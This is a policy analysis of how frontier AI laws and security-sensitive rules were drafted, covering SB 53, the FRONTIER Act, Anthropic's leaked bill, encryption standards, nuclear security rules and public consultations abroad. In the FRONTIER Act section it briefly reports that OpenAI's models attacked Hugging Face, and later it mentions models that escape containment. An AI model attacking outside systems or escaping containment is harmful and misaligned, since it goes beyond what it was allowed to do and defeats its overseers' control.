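In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, and asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments for about three weeks, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report did not endorse a particular bill.

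State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill before the legislature. That bill, SB 53, proposed whistleblower protections at AI companies and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote it around the report's recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with the law's main idea, that companies write their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

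The academics' influence on the law is easy to see, but the influence of people who commented on their draft is much harder to trace, because first the academics and then Wiener chose what to keep. Interest groups worked more directly on the bill. In California an outside organisation can act as a bill's official sponsor, and one of SB 53's sponsors was Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

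California publishes every version of a bill and marks the words that legislators have added or struck out. The marked-up text of its frontier AI bill shows that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits in early September. It does not show who asked for the change, though technology companies had fought compulsory audits elsewhere. New York's audit requirement was removed in a similar way.

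### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted a federal law that would override (or "preempt") state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan was motivated by Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. The two then negotiated in private for months. Neither had a leadership post on their committee, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

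They released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Obernolte said they wanted to hear from experts and the public before formally introducing the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group, had started running advertisements in Massachusetts earlier that week, before the text was released, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Within ten days the draft had critics in industry, civil society and the labour movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

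Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found that parts of the draft's transparency section came almost word for word from California's SB 53. The draft's sponsors also used that law's definition of a catastrophe, which they could borrow because the law was public.

On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill of nine sections. It dropped the draft's provisions on education, jobs, fraud and research. The table compares the frontier AI provisions of the June draft and the July bill, based on summaries that Trahan's office published.

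| Subject | Draft, June 4 | Bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Main test for the heavier duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over three years |
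| Outside checks | Government-licensed verifiers for all large developers | Licensed verifiers for the top tier only, and yearly audits for both tiers |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No provision | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend it |
| Responsible office | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no authorised budget |

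### Which criticisms the FRONTIER Act answered

The change on state laws is the clearest case of the drafters adopting a critic's suggestion. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the override a "generational mistake". Bullock objected in more detail that courts would probably look at what a state law did in practice, so the draft could void laws on chatbots for children if companies could obey them only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock suggested overriding only the state laws that the federal rules would replace, and most of the July bill's wording does that. The bill names three subjects for the override and expressly leaves states free to protect minors.

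But the bill also dropped the three-year limit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that nothing ties the override to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states still couldn't pass their own. The commentary says one added sentence would fix this, and that its author had already proposed that sentence two days earlier.

The sponsors answered part of the criticism about audits. Bullock had complained that the June draft did not say what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer in the top tier has 14 days to tell its verifier how it will respond to the findings. The verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate, and the government receives that opinion. The bill requires regulations on when companies must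 follow the verifier's advice, but does not itself order them to follow it.

Companies in the tier below got weaker supervision than the June draft had proposed. They could hire any auditor with "demonstrated competence", a phrase Illinois also uses. Bullock had already called the phrase too vague to keep auditors from competing to be lenient.

Criticism of the whistleblower section may have backfired. Bullock objected that it protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, although a company could create serious danger without committing one. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this, but the July bill has no whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the section the best-designed provision in the draft. The office's summary doesn't explain the omission. The sponsors may have wanted a bill that fewer committees would need to approve.

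One change followed a government decision rather than a request from commentators. On June 12, eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock was unsure whether the decision was right, but he criticised the government for improvising it under laws written for other purposes. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model for up to 45 days if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer can demand a hearing, and no other federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on those grounds.

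Other changes made the bill harder to carry out. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, a legal basis, a budget and special hiring powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill never mentions CAISI. The bill gives the work to an Under Secretary who appears in a single line of the definitions and would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations. Bullock had thought building federal expertise was one of the best reasons to pass the draft.

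The post also lists broken cross-references and points out that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. A dangerous model trained with less computing power could therefore escape the rules. Readers might have caught such problems in a second draft, but the sponsors did not publish one before introducing the bill.

Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill, and said "that process worked" in a statement on Obernolte's website. His claim is fair about the override of state laws. But the sponsors did not have to answer comments, so outsiders cannot tell which ones led to the other changes.

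The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September. Subramanyam also wanted new language on containment, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The legislative tracker LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce in early September (*US HB9925*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends on January 3, 2027.

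### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating among lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it required outside evaluators, overrode much the same state laws, and barred other federal officials from suspending a model. It used California's figures to define a catastrophe.

The two proposals differed mainly in how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce acts first, and a judge can usually review the decision only after a final order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking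 the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the companies they checked, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. But they would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

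Safety advocates objected within days. Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome checks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, was "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thought it might protect the public less than existing law does. Others complained that a statute that displaced state law but granted no rulemaking powers could not keep up with the technology.

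Anthropic's reasons have to be partly inferred. Hashim and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz think the company wanted protection from arbitrary treatment by the government. That is plausible, since the administration had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 four months earlier without a hearing. Anthropic could sincerely have wanted a judge to decide, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had also worried about arbitrary treatment. But Anthropic's solution also suits any developer that wants to keep selling a model the government thinks is dangerous.

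By October 20, four days of publicity had led Anthropic to promise a revision. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Anthropic made no firm promise to license evaluators or change the court procedure.

Companies and campaigners often give lawmakers draft text, which is not improper. But critics saw this draft only because somebody leaked it. They could not tell which offices had already read it, what Anthropic had said in meetings with them, or whether any of its wording had appeared in other bills. Sources also choose when to leak, and may do so after lawmakers have settled on a text. This leak came early enough to matter because Congress had passed nothing.

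People can publish model bills under their own names. Dean Ball, a policy writer, did so with the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute that would have created a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules. The June draft's override also lasted three years. This does not prove that Congress copied the idea, but anyone can compare the two texts.

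### The White House commitments

Officials and companies had been negotiating since at least the summer. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on July 2 that the talks covered benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models, and who should have access to them. The talks followed a June executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to new models. An earlier version had allowed much more time for review.

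On September 29 companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for all AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The two names appear to refer to the same document, but having two makes it harder for the public to follow what the companies have promised. Londoño welcomes the commitments as a path towards self-regulation but thinks they leave important questions open.

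On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because the commitments are voluntary, the government does not have to publish a proposal or answer comments on it. The companies that will follow the standards have been involved from the start, while the public has had no comparable role.

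### Expertise, candour and speed

The best argument for letting companies draft is that they know things legislators don't. Even Hashim, who disliked Anthropic's bill, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research. In August, Subramanyam had still been trying to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act. But this expertise is useful whether or not the text is public, and lawmakers could have used the good parts sooner if outsiders had already criticised the rest.

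Some of the experts have also changed jobs. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and Ball at OpenAI, while Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves mean that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, but they also make it harder to find experts with no past or future ties to the industry. They do not show that the companies influenced the earlier work.

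The need for candour is a better reason to start drafting in private than to keep the draft private. Obernolte had to accept real federal oversight, and Trahan had to accept limits on the states. Both positions were unpopular with their allies, and advertisements against Trahan were running before anyone outside could read the draft. The two might never have reached a deal in public, since, as Elster argues, drafters find it harder to compromise in front of an audience. But after publishing the deal, they narrowed its most disputed clause without falling out. Anthropic had less need for privacy because it was stating its own preferences, not negotiating with an opponent.

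The evidence on whether closed drafting is faster is mixed. The White House has got further than Congress this year. Six companies have accepted deadlines, while the FRONTIER Act is not yet law. But it is not clear that secrecy made the difference. In early July the Financial Times reported that an announcement on voluntary standards might be a week away, and the companies signed nearly three months later. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft, heard the criticism and introduced a bill in seven weeks. California went from draft report to signed law in about six months. Congress is slow mainly because a bill has to win votes in two chambers, and closed drafting does not change that.

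The White House could also publish a draft of the January standards. A three-week comment period, as California allowed for its report, would still fit before the deadline.

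## Security-sensitive rules written with public comment

Publishing a draft of the White House's January standards would raise the question of how much an AI rule can reveal without helping attackers. US agencies have faced the same question about encryption, attacks on nuclear plants, and the misuse of AI models. They took public comments on all three but withheld very different information.

| Subject | What the public could read | What stayed secret |
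|---|---|---|
| AES, the encryption standard of 2001 | Every candidate's design and the criticism of it | Almost nothing except each user's key |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number standard of 2006 | How the method worked | Where two of its constants came from |
| Weaknesses that AI models found in encryption, 2026 | That the weaknesses exist | Which methods they affect, and how |
| Nuclear security rule of 2007 | A general description of the attackers | The details of their numbers and weapons |
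| Draft guidelines on AI misuse, 2024 and 2025 | Both drafts in full | Nothing in the text |

### An open competition for encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message using a secret number, the key, so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1977 the predecessor of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for civilian agencies, adopted an encryption method for government use. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. IBM and the NSA left some of the design choices unexplained, and cryptographers suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness. By the early 1990s outside researchers had found that the unexplained choices made the method stronger. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, and within a few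 years the keys were too short to resist fast computers.

NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public. In January 1997 it asked what the new standard should require, and in September it invited anyone in the world to submit a design. Each team had to publish its design and the reasons for it, and let everyone use it for free if it won. NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998, and the teams spent the next two years looking for flaws in each other's work. Cryptographers found a serious flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where the company presented it.

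NIST cut the list to five in August 1999. At a conference the following April, it asked attendees about each finalist. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, did best, with 86 favourable votes and 10 unfavourable. NIST chose it that October, took comments on the draft standard for 90 days in 2001, and published the final version that November. The NSA had told NIST that all five finalists were good enough for unclassified data, and in 2003 it approved AES for classified documents too.

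Openness did little to weaken security. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will eventually learn the method, so a good method must be safe even if only the key is secret. The competition also gave the best-qualified critics a reason to work without pay, since a team that found a flaw in a rival's design improved its own chances. NIST had no design of its own to defend, so it lost nothing when a candidate failed.

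### A standard with an unexplained secret

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random-number generator. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. The NSA had developed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others and depended on two constants that the NSA had supplied without explaining how it chose them.

NIST had published a draft of the standard for comment in December 2005. Within months, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was less random than it should be. NIST adopted the standard anyway. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the generator's constants might also hold a secret that would let them predict its output. They did not claim that the NSA had done this, and nobody outside the agency could check. The generator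 stayed in the standard for another six years.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The New York Times linked the reports to the 2006 standard. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. It also reopened the standard for comment and removed the generator in the next revision. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its software.

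Public review found the problem years before Snowden's leaks, but this had no effect because NIST relied on the NSA's expertise and did not press the agency for an explanation. Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where one of the constants had come from. A member of the drafting group replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. In 2014 a panel of outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently.

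The critics also had less leverage than the AES teams. No rival would win if Dual_EC_DRBG was rejected, and most engineers just used one of the other generators. NIST let companies make their own constants, but they had to use the NSA's to get government certification.

NIST put both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG out for public comment, and both drew competent criticism. The main difference was that the NSA did not have to explain its constants, whereas every AES team had to explain its choices to people who wanted to prove it wrong.

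### Secret findings in 2026

Quantum computers could one day break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements in open competitions like the one for AES. AI models have recently begun to help test the candidates. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures. The company also published a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours. HAWK was still a candidate, so the flaw was found before anyone depended on it, as was the flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry in 1998.

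Other cryptographers could also check the result. Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that if an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can send people the code. Modest improvements on existing attacks are harder to verify, and even when a computer has checked the proof, an expert often has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world is still choosing replacement methods (quoted in Willison 2026).

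While testing unreleased models in the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption already in use and reported them privately to the government. On December 2 the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish how or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not name the affected encryption methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

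There is a good case for temporarily withholding the details. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them, and users have to move to other methods. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their systems but don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. If someone learned how to exploit the weaknesses today, most of the internet would be unprepared.

But the secrecy has already interfered with NIST's open way of working. On December 3, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this statement appears to concern papers Anthropic had already published, and that NIST did not address the undisclosed findings. NIST also plans a faster timetable for retiring older methods. If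 it asks for comments on the timetable, most people will be unable to tell whether the dates are too early or too late, because they do not know what is wrong with the methods. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who do know are sworn to secrecy, which would prevent the people with the most useful comments from giving them.

The government also failed to fully protect its secret. The NSA had to give the operators of sensitive systems a list of methods to find and replace. Within a day, cryptographers were comparing the methods on the list with those missing from it and publishing guesses about what the AI models had found. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reached a similar conclusion from the same document. The guesses may be wrong, but they show how hard it is to write useful instructions about a flaw without hinting at what the flaw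 is. Meanwhile, the public had little reliable information. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, lost more than a fifth of its value. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into rushed changes that take down important systems.

The four papers Anthropic published on November 30 show the alternative to secrecy. For two weeks there had been rumours that an AI model had secretly broken a widely used standard. One paper did describe a new way for a quantum computer to attack the post-quantum standards, but outside cryptographers could read it and judge the danger. The next day, Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The findings that remain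 secret may well be more serious, so publishing them could do more damage, but outsiders can't check the government's reassurance about them.

One possible compromise is to let independent experts see the findings and report their conclusions. In late November, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on disclosure. But Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website did not explain how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

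The NSA may also seek to control future research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, though VandeHei was unsure that all of them had. The sources also said the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI industry work, demand a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users can do. The agency has shared its proposals with the companies but has not published them, and Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements. If they were, the government might still avoid a comment period, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions.

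Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award and co-founded an encryption company, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open inquiry and independent review (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Wheatley reports that some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones, in which case a long pause would mostly hold back the defenders. Schneier likewise expected a pause to help for only a few months. Clearance rules would also probably exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers.

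The proposals are harder to trust because they come from the NSA. Privacy advocates doubt that an agency that breaks codes will always want weaknesses fixed, and Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Nothing public shows that the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them. But after Dual_EC_DRBG, many cryptographers will not accept the agency's word that it didn't, and a secret process gives them no way to check. VandeHei thought the government handled the discoveries sensibly, although he reported that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

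### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to be able to defend against a hypothetical attack called the "design basis threat". The stronger the imagined attackers, the more guards and barriers the owners must pay for. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC assumed a stronger attack, and in April 2003 it issued new requirements directly to plants without publishing the details. In 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to write a proper rule and listed 12 factors to consider, including attacks from the air.

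The part of the rule that the NRC published for comment in November 2005 described the attackers in general terms, as well trained and possibly helped by an insider. The NRC put the details that plants needed for planning into guidance that only authorised people could read. Commenters could therefore argue about which kinds of attack belonged in the rule, but not about whether the NRC had assumed enough attackers or the right weapons.

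The NRC received hundreds of comments, many of them form letters. The dispute that drew the most attention was over attacks by aircraft. A citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned the NRC in 2004 to make plants build shields against them. Industry representatives argued that private companies should not have to defend against attacks that only a military could stop. The NRC left aircraft out of the rule because it held that the armed forces and aviation authorities were responsible for stopping them, while plants should be ready to limit the damage. The main addition in the final rule, issued in March 2007, was an explicit mention of cyberattacks.

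Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which campaigned against a nuclear plant in California, challenged the rule in court, mainly because it left out air attacks. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2009, finding that the NRC had considered the issue and explained its decision. That year the NRC adopted a separate rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a crash by a large airliner. The commenters' concern therefore had some influence, though not on plants already running.

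Critics also objected to the NRC's test of what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. This test lets cost influence the definition of the threat, since owners who spend less on guards can defend against less. The public could not see how the NRC applied it, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could examine restricted records. In March 2006 the GAO reported that the NRC's threat specialists had shown drafts of the 2003 requirements to the industry, which objected to the cost of defending against certain weapons. Some of these weapons were missing from the final version. NRC officials told the auditors that they had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence.

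The GAO found that the process created the opportunity for industry influence, and the appearance of it, but did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result. The evidence probably supported no stronger finding. The GAO recommended that someone other than the threat specialists collect the industry's views. A member of the public who commented on the 2005 proposal could not have discovered any of this, because the evidence was in the difference between two restricted drafts. The auditors could see both drafts, and they described the problem in public without giving attackers anything useful. For the restricted part of a rule, an auditor with access may protect the public better than a longer comment period.

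### NIST's guidelines on AI misuse

NIST's draft guidelines on AI misuse come closest to safety rules for frontier models. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the agency to write guidance for developers of powerful models that could be misused. Its AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in July 2024. Dual-use models have both beneficial and harmful uses. The voluntary guidelines advised developers to plan for misuse before training a model, protect it from theft, test it for dangerous abilities, and delay its release until they had the risk under control.

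People had about six weeks to comment, and NIST received more than 70 responses from industry, universities and civil society. Its second draft, published in January 2025, gave more detailed advice on testing, with appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. NIST also extended its advice from the original developers to other companies that host, adapt or build on a model.

NIST also gave more weight in the second draft to "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Supporters of open models, which anyone can download, had long argued for this comparison. Companies that release open models had a commercial interest in the change, but many academics who study these models also had an interest in it. The change is therefore a fairly clear case of NIST adopting an argument from the public, but weak evidence of industry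 capture.

NIST did not need a restricted annex because its drafts, like the EU's Code, described types of tests but did not include the test questions. The appendices could therefore discuss dangerous subjects in some detail, but commenters could not judge whether any company's own tests were good enough.

The guidelines stalled for political reasons. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. NIST took comments until March, and in June the administration renamed the institute and gave it a narrower mission. By the end of 2025, NIST had not published a final version.

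## What decided success, failure and capture across the cases

NIST changed its AI guidelines in response to comments, but they stalled under a new president. Several drafts in other countries also stalled after public input changed them, so it helps to ask separately why public input changed a text and why the text took effect. In the table of ten processes, "duty to respond" means a legal obligation to answer contributions or formally consider them.

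| Case | Sponsor | Stage opened | Participation | Traceable uptake | Deciding body | Duty to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Civil, Brazil | Justice ministry | Principles, then text | About 2,000 comments | Court-order rule for removing posts | Congress | No | Law, 2014 |
| Copyright reform, Brazil | Culture ministry | Text | Almost 8,000 contributions | Not traced | President's office, then Congress | No | Never reached Congress |
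| Uber rules, Taiwan | Volunteers and a minister | Problem and ideas | 2,000 to 4,000 people | Seven shared statements | Government | No, but it promised to use them | Rules adopted |
| Online alcohol sales, Taiwan | Volunteers and a minister | Ideas | About 450 people | Sales limits in the bill | Parliament | No | Withdrawn, 2016 |
| Equal marriage, Finland | Campaigners | Agenda, with a full bill | 166,851 signatures | Change to the Marriage Act | Parliament | Yes | Law, in force 2017 |
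| Off-road traffic, Finland | Environment ministry | Problem and ideas | About 700 people | None | Ministry, then parliament | No | No bill |
| Constitution, Iceland | Elected drafters | Text | 204 people | 29 proposals | Parliament, twice | No | No vote |
| Code of Practice, EU | AI Office | Text | About 1,000 people | Hard to trace | Commission | No | Adopted, 2025 |
| Net neutrality repeal, US | FCC | Text | About 25 million comments, most of them fake | Not traced | FCC | Yes | Rules repealed |
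| FRONTIER Act, US | Two members of Congress | Text | Not counted | Narrower override of state laws | Congress | No | Not yet law |

### Explanations that do not fit

The amount of participation does not explain the outcomes. Brazil's copyright reform drew almost 8,000 contributions, according to Valente and Mizukami of Creative Commons Brazil. That was about four times as many as the Marco Civil drew, but only the Marco Civil became law. Finland's maternity and copyright initiatives gathered similar numbers of signatures, but only the maternity initiative succeeded.

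Good discussion was not enough to get a draft enacted either. Participants in Taiwan's alcohol consultation ended a four-year deadlock, and Iceland's drafters agreed unanimously, but both texts lapsed.

Whether drafters can change one part of a text without reopening the rest, as they could with rights in Iceland, seems to matter more than whether the subject is narrow. The reforms of alcohol sales and snowmobile traffic were narrow and neither survived, while the much broader Marco Civil did.

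Useful comments on a technical subject probably require a knowledgeable community, but both Brazilian projects had one. Such communities can also split. In 2013 Brazil's Congress passed a separate law on the societies that collect musicians' royalties, and Valente and Mizukami expected some supporters of the wider copyright reform to lose interest because they had got what they wanted.

A duty to respond gives participants an answer, but officials can still reject their proposals. US agencies have the strictest duty, but they usually leave a rule unchanged even when they cite a comment, and Finland's parliament has approved only about a tenth of the initiatives it has received. Brazil's justice ministry had no duty to respond, yet it rewrote its article on content removal. *Marco Civil vs. Copyright Reform* (Valente, Kira and Ruiz, 2017) found that responsiveness was a challenge for both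 Brazilian drafts, so it can hardly explain why only one succeeded.

### Control of the next step

Political timing fits nearly every case as an explanation, because once a law has passed, anyone can say that the moment was right. The explanation is useful only if it points to something an observer could have checked beforehand.

One deciding factor is who controls the next formal step. Someone must send a draft to parliament, schedule a vote or sign it, and that person must want it enough to accept the political consequences. Taiwan's alcohol bill and Finland's traffic reform were both unfinished when a new government took over, so the people who had invited the public to contribute no longer controlled the next step.

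Brazil's copyright reform is more revealing because it failed even after regaining a minister's support. In 2011 Ana de Hollanda became culture minister. She was a singer with close ties to the recording industry and to the royalty-collection office, which was one of the draft's main opponents, and she replaced most of the ministry's copyright staff. Her successor, Marta Suplicy, supported the reform and rehired the official who had led the work. By early 2014 the bill was in the president's office, ready to go to Congress, but Suplicy did not control that step. Valente and Mizukami explain that the government did not want another controversial bill before that year's election.

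Leaders with control over a bill also need a reason to advance it. Rousseff was president throughout the Marco Civil's years in Congress, but she made the bill urgent only after Snowden's revelations gave her a reason to.

Iceland fits this explanation less well. The parties that had started the reform still had a majority when the bill was ready, but they never held the first of the two votes it needed. Nobody independently measured how much they wanted the reform, so blaming a lack of will risks being circular. Later events fit the explanation better. Hudson notes that the Pirate Party, which wanted to revive constitutional reform, led the polls from spring 2015 to spring 2016. The Independence Party then won the most seats, and the draft did not advance.

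Uptake of a proposed change seems to depend on whether it would deprive a powerful group of something it wanted. That would explain why Brazilian commenters changed the article on content removal but not the one on connection logs.

France and Chile are test cases for these two explanations. If they are right, a government bill whose sponsor stays in office should pass, and it should include changes proposed by the public on points that no strong interest opposes.

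### France's Digital Republic law

In September 2015 Axelle Lemaire, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, put a draft bill of 30 articles online for three weeks. It covered public data, access to research, network neutrality and other subjects. Visitors could rewrite an article, with their changes marked in green, argue for or against it, link to a source, or vote. About 31,000 people took part. They made 8,500 contributions and cast 147,000 votes (Laurent, Badouard and colleagues, 2018, *Les outils numériques gouvernementaux au service de la loi*).

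The government promised to answer the proposals with the most votes. In *Consultation République numérique*, Morandi (2015) urged readers of a free-software site to take part because of this promise, while admitting that everyone was still wary. The government published more than 200 replies, made 90 changes to the bill, and added five articles.

The most visible change benefited scientists. The draft would have made them wait 12 months before posting published articles online for free, or 24 months in the humanities and social sciences. After the consultation, the government halved both periods. Video-game players asked for legal recognition of their competitions, and others asked for a right to host their own data at home. An opinion from a committee of the Sénat, the upper house, lists that right as an article of the bill. Parliament kept all three changes in the final text, the Sénat's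 *Projet de loi pour une République numérique* (2016).

Some of the most popular ideas did worse. Many participants wanted public bodies to give priority to free software, but the law only requires them to encourage its use. Article 8 of the draft had defined an "informational commons", which included works no longer under copyright, and would have let approved associations sue to protect it. CNNum (2016), the government's advisory council on digital affairs, said that participants had strongly supported the idea. Rights holders opposed it and met officials at the prime minister's office on November 5, 18 days after the consultation closed. Rees (2015) reported that the government would withdraw the article "for now". The National Assembly debated the idea in January, but the law contains no such definition.

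France therefore fits both explanations, though the passage of the law is weak evidence. The law was a priority of a government that could get its bills through parliament, so it would probably have passed without any consultation. The pattern of uptake is better evidence, because it differs from what we would expect if the most popular proposals had been adopted. Laurent and colleagues report that digital-rights groups saw more progress in form than in substance, and regretted how few of the public's proposals had survived.

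The version of the bill that reached the Sénat had a new clause asking the government to report on whether every bill needed an online consultation, but by 2019 no ministry had put another draft bill through the same process.

### Chile's popular initiatives

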